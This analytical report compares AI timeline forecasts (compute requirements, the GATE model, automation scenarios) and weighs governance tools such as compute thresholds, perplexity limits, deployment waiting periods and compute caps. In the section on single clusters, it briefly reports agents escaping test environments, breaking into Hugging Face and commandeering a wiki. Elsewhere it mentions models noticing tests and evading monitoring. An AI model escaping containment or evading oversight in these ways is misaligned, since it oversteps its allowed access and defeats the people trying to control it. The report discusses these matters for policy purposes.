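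The main remaining dispute is over the cost of the training run, where estimates differ by a factor of about two million. The computing requirement accounts for a factor of roughly 30,000 and the rate of algorithmic progress for a factor of 64. The final run would cost far more than the wages it replaces at the high end, and less than a tenth of what OpenAI spends on development in a year at the low end. The value of the work is nearly the same in both cases, so arguing about the wage bill can't settle whether transformative AI is affordable.

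### A model that joins the two methods

*GATE* calculates the cost of training and the value of labor together. In this model, investment pays for chips and research, which increase the supply of effective compute. Developers can then train AI that does more tasks and run more copies of it. This raises economic output, and part of the increase pays for the next round of investment.

The model measures that supply as

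effective compute = FLOP per year from all chips × S

S is the efficiency of software relative to 2025. The stock of chips grows with spending and loses 30 percent a year as hardware fails or goes out of date. Software improves at the rate

growth rate of S = θ × I^0.14 ÷ S^φ

where I is yearly spending on software research, and θ and φ are constants. Doubling the spending makes software improve only about 10 percent faster, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Growth starts at 70 percent a year and fades to nothing as S approaches 10,000, the model's limit on how much better than 2025 software can get.

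Effective compute then determines how much work AI can do:

share of tasks AI can do = 10% + 90% × log(C ÷ C₀) ÷ log(C₁ ÷ C₀)

C is the effective compute behind the best model. C₁ is the effective compute needed to do every task, which Epoch AI set at 10^36.5 FLOP. C₀, about 4 × 10^30 FLOP, is the point at which AI begins to add to the 10 percent of tasks that machines can already do. Between C₀ and C₁, each tenfold increase in C adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks that machines can do. C also counts the benefit of letting a model reason longer on hard tasks, which can replace up to a 316-fold increase in training compute. With the full benefit, a training run of 10^34 effective FLOP is enough for full automation.

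Inference compute supplies the workers:

machine workers on a task = inference compute assigned to it ÷ compute needed to match one person

The compute needed per worker ranges from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest, which is the yearly output of about 30 H100s. The average over all tasks is one and a half H100s, but the hardest tenth of tasks accounts for 87 percent of the total. At the model's 2025 prices, chips to match a billion people spread evenly over all tasks would cost about $48 trillion. A year of better chips and software cuts that to about $22 trillion, within a factor of two of the cost of the fleet in the first table.

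Human and machine workers together produce the economy's output, Y:

Y = A × L^0.65 × K^0.35

L = (average of n^(−0.65) over all tasks)^(−1/0.65)

K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, and A is a constant. L is effective labor, and n is the number of workers, human or machine, on each task. The negative exponent makes tasks depend on one another, so a shortage of workers on one task limits the value of all the others. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

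The table shows how these equations relate to each other. Its last column assumes that unlimited machine workers are available for the tasks AI can do, that people all move to the remaining tasks, and that ordinary capital doesn't change.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Training run needed, in effective FLOP | Output compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 × 10^29 | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 5 × 10^30 | 3.1 times |
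| 70% | 10^32 | 7.3 times |
| 90% | 2 × 10^33 | 45 times |
| 100% | 10^34 | Limited only by chips and other capital |

The training run that automates half of all tasks is only 1/2,000 the size of the one that automates everything, but it could triple output. Partial automation can therefore pay for much of the computing that full automation needs.

Potlogea and Ho report that in simulations the world economy can grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do just 30 percent of tasks, although growth above 30 percent needs AI that can do 50 to 70 percent. They had expected the unautomated tasks to slow growth more. They don't take the timing literally and consider the model's default result of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

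### Why the model invests $25 trillion

In *GATE*, an imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital to maximize a typical household's benefit from consumption over time. For 2025, the planner puts $25 trillion into AI, about 24 percent of the world's output. Epoch AI gave the figure as nearly $20 trillion when it released *GATE* in March 2025. Actual spending on AI data centers and equipment is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

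The planner's $25 trillion is about 180,000 times the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run. The reason for spending so much is the value of labor. If full automation would produce work worth $50 trillion a year, getting it a year sooner is worth nearly that much, less a discount for the wait. With the model's 5 percent discount rate, moving full automation from ten years away to nine is worth

$50 trillion × e^(−0.05 × 9.5) ≈ $31 trillion

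today. Spending an extra $25 trillion now would then pay off if it brought full automation forward by about ten months. This is only a rough guide, since machines would eventually produce far more than people do now and would cost something to run.

Little of the money would go to a single training run. Some of it would buy chips to run the AI workers and the factories that make those chips. Research is worth paying for because it makes the final run affordable. At 2025 efficiency, a run of 10^34 FLOP would take $10,000 trillion of chips running for a year. If software improved to the model's limit, the same run would take $1 trillion of chips with no improvement in hardware.

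Automating ordinary work matters more to this argument than automating research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labor overall as on labor for research and development. It also attributes only about a fifth of the growth in American labor productivity since 1988 to research spending. An investor who expected AI to replace only researchers would have much less reason to spend trillions.

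Actual spending on AI is far below $25 trillion, and Potlogea and Ho aren't sure why. Making research less productive in the model, to reflect benefits that go to competitors and the public, barely changed the initial investment. When they also made investors doubt that full automation was possible, the initial investment fell to 15 percent of world output, which is still many times what companies spend. They take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, leaving aside any harm AI might do.

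A simpler explanation is that the planner counts benefits that no company receives. Suppose AI companies expect to automate only remote work, worth $20 trillion a year, and to keep 10 percent of its value. Automating it in nine years instead of ten would be worth about $1.2 trillion to them, close to what the industry spends now. The match may be a coincidence, because nobody knows how much sooner a year of spending brings automation. But it suggests that investors could be acting sensibly even if the planner's answer is right for society.

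### How far to trust the 2034 date

With its default settings, Epoch AI's model gives 2034 as the year AI can first do every task, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025). This date comes from one run with a middle value for each setting. Epoch AI doesn't treat the model's results as its own forecasts and recommends using them to study how investment and automation interact.

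The computing requirement is the weakest input. Epoch AI took 10^36.5 FLOP from Cotra's biological anchors, with a range of 10^33 to 10^41, so the date depends on her uncertain comparison of a brain with a computer. The baseline years also seem mismatched, because Cotra's figure assumes the algorithms of 2020, while *GATE* measures effective compute from 2025 and doesn't adjust for the progress in between. If algorithms improved threefold a year over those five years, the requirement should be about 10^34 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^32 FLOP if they improved sixfold a year. The credit for longer reasoning would reduce the necessary training run further.

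Correcting this would bring the date forward, possibly by years. In Davidson's similarly structured model, using Crox's lower requirement moved the date by about eight years. Software progress of 70 percent a year also looks too slow compared with the threefold to tenfold gains researchers have since estimated.

The assumed investment of $25 trillion has the opposite effect, because companies never spent that much. The assumed cost of expanding the chip supply is too high, which pushes the date back the other way. In the model, if the world adds as much computing in a year as it already has, each added unit costs an average of ten times the normal price. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing tripled in 2025, and reports that the price of renting chips rose by only about 30 percent in early 2026. The 2034 date could turn out to be right, but mostly because these large errors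 happened to offset each other.

The model has no data constraint, so developers never run short of text or RL tasks, and teaching AI an additional occupation costs nothing beyond the computing. It also assumes that software can replace physical workers without robots. These structural assumptions make automation look easier than it is. But the model also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would make growth faster.

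Because the model uses a single planner, it also leaves out competition, which might lead rival companies to duplicate each other's research, hold back an AI model, or release one early to win customers. It has no prices or wages either, so users can't check its results against the markets that would show the first signs of automation.

Very large runs may also hit a physical limit. The paper cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph showing that the time it takes to move data between chips could severely limit training beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. Even with software at its limit, the model requires 10^30 actual FLOP for full automation, well inside that range.

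### Scenarios that start from automation

In September 2026, Anthropic's research institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which sets out three paths for the economy up to 2030 without using a computing requirement. Users of the model choose how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it improves each task, and whether it replaces workers or helps them. The model then calculates the effects on output, wages and jobs.

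In the modest scenario, output in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, and unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points. In the substantial scenario, output is 8.3 percent higher and employment in cognitive jobs, such as management, sales and office work, falls by 4 percent.

In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is 32 percent higher than without AI and grows by 15 percent a year, while labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Cognitive wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, but wages in other jobs are 34 percent higher because richer buyers want more of the work that AI can't do.

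Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. Their model treats all capital as one thing, so cheaper chips or a larger training run affect the results only if the user assumes they change how much AI can do. The results therefore don't depend on Cotra's anchors or any other estimate of the training requirement. They also don't show which scenario will happen, and 2030 is only the year in which the calculation ends.

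The two models agree more than their starting points would suggest. With weaker returns to research, doubtful investors and workers who can't change tasks, GATE's economy grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of all tasks. In the extreme scenario, growth is 15 percent when AI does almost half of cognitive tasks, a smaller share of all work. The agreement is only moderate evidence, because both models build output from tasks in similar ways. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks are harder to substitute for one another than in GATE, which should make bottlenecks worse.

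They find that AI's help with research raises labor productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030. Research in their model still depends on physical work, and new ideas take time to accumulate. They call this a probable lower bound because the model leaves out important ways better research could speed up automation. Davidson's model includes such feedback, which is one reason it gives much earlier dates once AI begins to help.

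Almost all the difference between the three scenarios comes after 2027. So far, AI has had little visible effect on employment, which fits both the modest scenario and the early part of the extreme one. Job statistics for 2026 are therefore poor evidence against an early date. The institute surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers came close to the substantial scenario, but these answers show what people expect rather than what AI will do.

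### The dates side by side

The table separates the date when AI can do the work (capability) from the date when it actually does the work (deployment).

| Method | Target | Date | Kind of date | Assumption that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, Greenblatt's threshold | AI companies earn $2 trillion a year | Late 2028 to late 2030 | Deployment | How fast revenue keeps growing |
| Revenue, Erdil's forecast | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 | Deployment | How much growth slows with each doubling |
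| Fleet size | Chips to match a billion knowledge workers | Early to mid-2028 | Needed for deployment | Computing needed to match one person |
| Cotra's biological anchors | One affordable transformative model | 2050, later revised to 2040 | Capability | How fast algorithms improve |
| Crox's update of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy | Around 2030 | Capability | The gap between automating some work and all of it |
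| *GATE* | AI able to do every task | 2034 | Capability | The requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecast | An automated coder | 2028 | Capability, for coding only | How good AI must be to replace every programmer |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | AI does almost half of cognitive work | 2030 | Deployment, assumed | The automation path the user chooses |

Epoch AI counted about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and expected the total to roughly triple in 2026, so the fleet dates start from 60 million. Starting from 20 million today would make those dates about a year later.

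Much of the spread in dates arises because the forecasts predict different things. Kokotajlo's automated coder could arrive in 2028 even if no AI could yet run a hotel or plan a building. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* reports that a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date for artificial general intelligence of either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. A gap between two dates may therefore reflect different targets rather than a disagreement about technology.

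The underlying disagreement is about whether present growth will last long enough. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. They have grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of that computing. If their computing keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry does.

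To keep quadrupling after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even with better chips. Just doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $16 trillion in 2031, about a seventh of what the world now produces. Epoch AI thinks growth like that is possible only if AI has begun to speed up the economy dramatically. The feedback between automation and investment would have to be operating in the real economy by then.

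An error in the estimated training requirement therefore shifts the forecast date more in later years than it does now. While effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, an estimate ten times too low means that transformative AI arrives about a year later than forecast. If spending stopped growing, and chips improved by 30 percent a year and algorithms threefold, the same error would mean a delay of about 1.7 years. The delay would be longer if algorithms also improved more slowly for lack of experiments.

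A long wait is more likely than the median dates suggest. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a median date of mid-2032 for an automated coder, with a 10 percent chance that it arrives by mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance that it arrives after 2085. The group has since moved its dates earlier, but a forecast skewed this far toward late dates can have an early median and still leave a good chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive for decades.

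### When AI can do the work and when it does

After developers train a model that can do a job, employers still need time to replace workers with it. They need enough chips, a low enough price and a way to check the results, and they have to reorganize their work around it. Some will also face regulators or unions. Estimates of when AI could do a job leave out most of these delays. Potlogea and Ho point out that "full automation" in their simulations is the point at which AI could do every task, even if people still do many of them.

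How scarce chips would be depends on when the model arrives. If a model capable of all remote work appeared today, the world would have the equivalent of roughly 60 million H100s. If those chips did nothing else and each ran one agent around the clock, they could do the work of about 260 million people, or roughly a quarter of all knowledge workers. Deployment could therefore take longer because of the shortage. If the same model appeared in 2034, there would probably be more than enough chips to run it, and the change could be more sudden.

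Habits and organizations may take longer to change than chips take to build. Suppose a capable model arrives in 2029 and each year employers hand over 25 percent of the remote work that people still do. Machines would do half of all remote work by mid-2031 and 90 percent by 2037. If employers handed over only 10 percent a year, machines would reach half around 2035 and 90 percent around 2051. These rates are only illustrations, but a forecaster who expects the technology before 2030 and one who expects people to keep most office jobs well into the 2030s could both be right.

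Greenblatt and Kokotajlo disagree with Erdil about when the technology will arrive, although the same reasoning could in principle reconcile their kind of date with Erdil's 2045. Erdil expects the technology itself to take that long and would give a late date even if employers adopted every new system at once. A test of whole jobs, such as Epoch AI's office tasks, could show who is right about capability long before employment figures do.

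Deployment can also start before the capability date. Epoch AI expects AI to take over jobs in waves, over several years or even decades, and expects large numbers of workers to lose their jobs before AI can fully automate research. It argues that research needs more than reasoning. It judged that only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do need reasoning alone, while many of the others involve handling samples or running equipment. Epoch AI reasons that by the time AI can do all these tasks, it should be able to do most other jobs too.

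That is a good argument about medicine, but AI research happens mostly on computers. National job figures have hardly moved, yet METR found that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress, which fits the opposite order better. AI could transform the few companies that build it some years before it transforms their customers' offices, in which case the public would get little warning from the labor market.

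Even after deployment, AI may replace a large share of human work without an equally large rise in unemployment. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work in 2030, but only one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Some of the others keep their old jobs and do the parts that AI can't, and some move into work such as construction, where pay is rising. Unemployment figures would therefore miss much of the change. The share of existing tasks that machines perform would measure deployment better, but statistical agencies couldn't calculate it from their usual counts of people with and without jobs.

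## What each estimate implies for governments trying to steer AI

Whom a government can regulate to steer AI depends on which costs are high. If training is expensive, few companies can do it, and rules on large training runs will reach all of them. If training is cheap but replacing workers takes a vast number of chips, many groups may have a capable model, but only a few will be able to use it widely. Influence then lies with chipmakers, data center builders, power suppliers, lenders and the firms that put AI to work. Governments would also have more time to act, since it takes years to build up that many chips and reorganize offices.

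### Few developers or many

If training transformative AI takes as much as 10^36.5 FLOP, the run would cost $94 trillion today, more than any company or country could pay. If the run cost $3 billion instead, the big technology companies and many governments could pay for it. A run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, costs about $185 million, which hundreds of companies could afford. It needs 40,000 H100s, roughly one in 1,500 of the world's AI chips, so an inspector won't find it by looking for unusually large data centers.

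Including experiments and failed runs, the cost is closer to $1 billion or $2 billion, which limits how many developers can go first but does less to stop others from copying them.

A fleet is much harder to hide. Matching the hours of a billion knowledge workers would take about 330 data centers the size of the one built for Anthropic and Amazon, and each would need land, a grid connection and billions of dollars in financing. There are also few owners. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The five AI labs with the most computing probably used less than half of the total, so rules for chip owners would cover more of the world's chips than rules written only for those labs.

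The extra time may be shorter than it looks, because enough chips to match a billion knowledge workers could exist by 2028. A planning office has much more influence over a data center before it is built than afterwards. Governments could still regulate the firms that use AI, but remote work crosses borders easily, so if a country restricts AI in its offices, its companies may buy the same work from abroad.

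### One cluster may be enough

The main objection to relying on fleet cost is that a system can be dangerous without replacing anybody's job. Suppose a group rents 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour, which costs about $175 million a year. If each agent needs between a third of a chip and two chips, the group can run 5,000 to 30,000 agents around the clock, matching the working hours of 21,000 to 126,000 full-time employees. That would be a tiny fraction of the world's workforce but an enormous team of hackers, and it would use only about one in 6,000 of the world's AI chips.

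Events in 2026 support the objection. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments over the summer, broke into Hugging Face (a site where developers share AI models), and took over a German software wiki to use as a message board. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about misbehavior by its agents. None of this required mass deployment, and neither does using AI to speed up AI research, which happens inside a few companies.

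Parrack, of the research group Forethought, offers a partial answer. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, so it could run several AI defenders for every AI attacker and still have more AI workers than China for everything else. This might help against hacking, though defenders have to find every weak point because an attacker needs only one. It would help much less against a pathogen designed with AI.

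The high cost of a fleet therefore gives governments time to deal with unemployment, falling wages and the concentration of economic power, but little protection from an AI system that escapes control or helps somebody carry out an attack. To reduce those dangers, governments have to regulate models before anyone deploys them widely, which most existing laws try to do with a compute threshold.

### Compute thresholds in law

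A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which extra legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Such thresholds are popular with lawmakers because a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $18.5 million at the prices used above. The developer then has to test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users, and it can change the threshold.

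Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3 percent would be about $2 billion. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

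California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The fine for a violation can reach $1 million, a tiny fraction of the largest European fine.

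The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computing costs, along with cheaper models distilled from them. When the governor signed the bill that December, she and the legislators agreed to replace the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test and to start enforcement in January 2027.

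A revenue test spares universities and small firms, and it keeps a company covered by the law even when its latest models need little computing. But a well-funded lab that sells nothing, or keeps its best model for its own research, could have a dangerous system and no revenue, so the test would miss it. A spending test would cover that lab, but only until training costs fell below the threshold.

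The United States also nearly had a national compute threshold. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have controlled exports of certain models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework.

### How many models will cross the lines

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier when negotiators settled on it in 2023. The largest training run that year, for Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. By April 2025, about 30 public models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025).

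Kumar and Manning forecast how many more would follow. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, that 40 percent of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and that this share would then fall to 30 percent. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of ten of the largest run used 90 percent of training compute. They allowed the largest run to use 5 to 50 percent of each year's total.

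| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of new models above each threshold also rises every year, so a regulator with a fixed staff would fall further behind. The actual number covered by the EU's AI Act could be lower, because the Act excludes models available only outside the EU, or higher, because it can apply to companies that modify somebody else's model. The database also omits many less prominent models.

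Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a workload that a small agency could plan for.

The forecast assumes that developers will keep putting much of their computing power into large final training runs. If more of them do what Kaplan reports Anthropic did in 2026, fewer models will cross the thresholds than Kumar and Manning expected. The regulators' job would then look easier, even though models below the thresholds were improving.

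### When capable models fall below a fixed line

Under SB 53, one training run above 10^26 FLOP is enough to make Anthropic a covered developer, since it has certainly earned more than $500 million. But the law also requires a public report for each new frontier model, and a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP doesn't count as one, however capable it is. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are below that threshold. Some are probably still above the European threshold, which may therefore turn out to be more useful.

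The compute threshold becomes less useful every year. Suppose the largest run takes 10^26 FLOP and produces a model with some dangerous ability. The table shows how soon another developer could reach the same ability while staying below various thresholds, assuming chip prices stay the same and the largest runs grow 4.1-fold a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Needs less than 10^25 FLOP | Costs less than $1 million | Falls below the relative threshold |
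|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.8 years | 11 months |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.9 years | 9 months |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2.3 years | 7 months |

A relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it stops covering a given ability soonest, because the threshold rises while the compute needed for that ability falls. It makes sense if the main worry is the unknown abilities of the newest models. To keep covering a known ability, such as helping somebody make a pathogen, a threshold would have to fall by a factor of three to ten every year, and it would soon cover many harmless models.

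Lawmakers can avoid this by using FLOP only to decide which models to test, then basing duties on the test results. The European Commission's power to designate smaller models is a step in that direction. But the Commission can use that power effectively only if it learns about a model in time, and developers have no duty to notify it of models below the threshold.

### Limiting how well a model predicts

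In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring what a model has learned instead of what it cost to train. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a modern model's ability comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity is another way of writing a model's loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

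perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means that, on average, the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Better algorithms reduce the loss even when training compute stays the same, so a limit on FLOP goes out of date in a way that a limit on perplexity wouldn't.

Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects such models to be harder for developers to audit, and they may be better at noticing tests. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would promise not to cross until they reach a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to reading a model's written reasoning, according to the passage quoted by Davidmanheim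 (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, replied in December. He agrees that the measure is an excellent research tool and helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he has three objections to using it as a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) describes his objections.

One problem with a limit on pretraining loss is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on a scale of overall ability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If OpenAI had promised in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's loss, it could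 still have made most of the progress of those years.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could raise the measured loss without making a model much weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that appears there, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one or find it hard to decide whether an unusual training method was a trick.

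The third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing AI that doesn't do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica adds that companies could look for better ways to train while they wait at the limit.

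A less serious problem is that companies divide text into tokens differently. If a passage has a total loss of 700 and one company splits it into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.70. A company that predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 1,300 tokens has a loss per token of 0.54. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so it would reach an unadjusted limit on loss per token sooner. Dividing by the number of characters instead fixes this, and OpenAI staff were quick to say that such an adjustment would be easy.

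Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the best estimate of how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. Ivanov took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and used a statistical model to separate the effect of better pretraining from the effect of everything after it. At a fixed perplexity, the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. A limit would therefore have slowed progress to about 52 percent of its actual speed, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent.

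Ivanov says a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, because companies that reached it would move people and chips into reinforcement learning. He also isn't sure that results for open models apply to the leading companies. Halving the speed of progress would still be a large effect for a policy that needs only one number, which is why Larsen and colleagues support the proposal, although they prefer other proposals.

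They worry most about what would happen when the limit ended. Companies would keep finding better algorithms that they couldn't use in a bigger or better pretrained model. After a year, those algorithms might be three to ten times as efficient, and a company that broke the agreement, or a rival that stole the methods, could catch up very quickly. Their proposal would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well.

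Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to measure, and companies would have to agree on the tests.

### Limiting how companies use models and chips

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes three ways for governments to slow AI down. They can limit inputs such as computing power, require developers to meet a safety standard before going further, or allow only a set amount of progress in a given period. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects politicians to want some kind of slowdown soon. If nobody has prepared a better method, he thinks they will use a crude one, such as closing a lab or banning new models.

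In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes a law that uses the second and third (Amodei, 2026). It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model. The government could block a release or a training run through a defined administrative process.

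Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that companies can build it safely. He also wants to keep export controls on chips.

A waiting period restricts what a company does with a finished model, so unlike limits on training, it still applies when training is cheap. But it has to cover everyone who could use the model for AI research, including customers after a public release. It also requires evaluators who can tell whether thousands of internal agents are working on the company's products or on its next model.

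Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the waiting period but thinks it is too short. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project used their forecasting model to compare several measures. They made the generous assumption that the waiting period would apply to every small improvement in a model.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
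| A 14-day wait | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to nearly all white-collar work |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to nearly all white-collar work |
| A 15 percent cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year to the point where AI research accelerates itself |

Anthropic has adopted the first measure and is trying the second as an experiment. Postponing a run has so little effect because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. All these figures have wide error bars.

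*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the cap. AI companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. The companies would then take most of the computing they use for capabilities research, which makes models more capable, and shift it to serving customers and safety research. In an example disclosure, a company starts with 64 percent of its computing on capabilities research and 19 percent on serving customers.

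Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives a rough check. Going from 64 to 15 percent cuts the computing for experiments to less than a quarter of its former level. If research labor stays the same, progress slows to about half its former speed. If AI does most of the research labor, the cap also cuts the number of AI researchers, and progress slows to about a quarter of its former speed. The cap therefore slows progress more as AI takes over research, unless AI learns to make progress with far fewer experiments.

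Leicht thinks limits of this kind are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they are also fairly easy to game. For example, if a company's models train while serving customers, the company could count that training as customer service. The example disclosure has a separate entry for customer work that the company trains on, which suggests that Larsen and Dean expect this.

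*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), from the same group, finds that caps work about as well as waiting periods overall, or slightly better. A waiting period allows only older models to do AI research. Caps take effect immediately, but waiting periods have more effect over the long term. Ignoring politics, elifland and romeo would use both.

Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. He doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. He thinks it will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so he wants a pause in AI research and an international agreement. Parrack thinks the United States could slow down by itself, because its real lead is in computing power, which China would need years to match. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the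 computing power of a Chinese one, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal ability.

America's advantage is smaller if China combines its chips in one project. With a ninth of America's total, China can have at most a tenth of the world's AI computing, and OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025. A single American company would then have about as much computing as the whole Chinese project, or a little more. To keep the larger advantage while slowing down, American companies would have to share computing or rely on export controls.

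### What it costs a state to take part

How much a government would have to spend depends on whether it wants to train a model, keep up with the leading developers or build a machine workforce. Many countries could pay $185 million for a training run. Far fewer could match the $32 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on training in 2026, and no country could easily pay $11.5 trillion for a machine workforce to match a billion workers.

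Leicht puts the cost of a frontier project funded jointly by several allied countries at about $500 billion. OpenAI expects to spend nearly $440 billion on training through 2030, so $500 billion is a reasonable price for keeping up with one leading company for several years. If the countries spent it all on data centers at $50,000 per H100-equivalent, they would get about 10 million chips, a sixth of what the world has now. If each chip ran one agent around the clock, the agents could work as many hours as 44 million full-time workers.

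Staying slightly behind the leader costs much less than matching it. If effective compute at the frontier grows 10.7-fold a year, a state that spends a tenth as much as the leader on each training run, using equally good methods, is only about a year behind. If its methods are also a third as efficient, it is about 17 months behind. That lag may be acceptable to a government that mainly wants tax software, medical advice or translation in its own language, but it may not be to one that fears attacks by the newest models.

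By the same arithmetic, dangerous abilities spread, and distilling a stronger model can spread them even more cheaply. Slowing the frontier delays the first appearance of an ability but doesn't by itself stop others from copying it later. Leicht gives the example of network defenders who are still dealing with Anthropic's Claude Mythos when an open model catches up with it. The time between the two models matters to them because they can use it to repair their systems.

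Cheaper training also makes secrets more valuable. A thief could take a better algorithm or the finished weights in a file, while smuggling 40,000 chips would require trucks. Parrack argues that America's lead in models is an illusion if rivals can distill or steal them, and that leading labs aren't on course to protect themselves from a determined state. A government relying on a research lead may therefore gain more from better security than from another year of chip purchases.

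### Where each lever works

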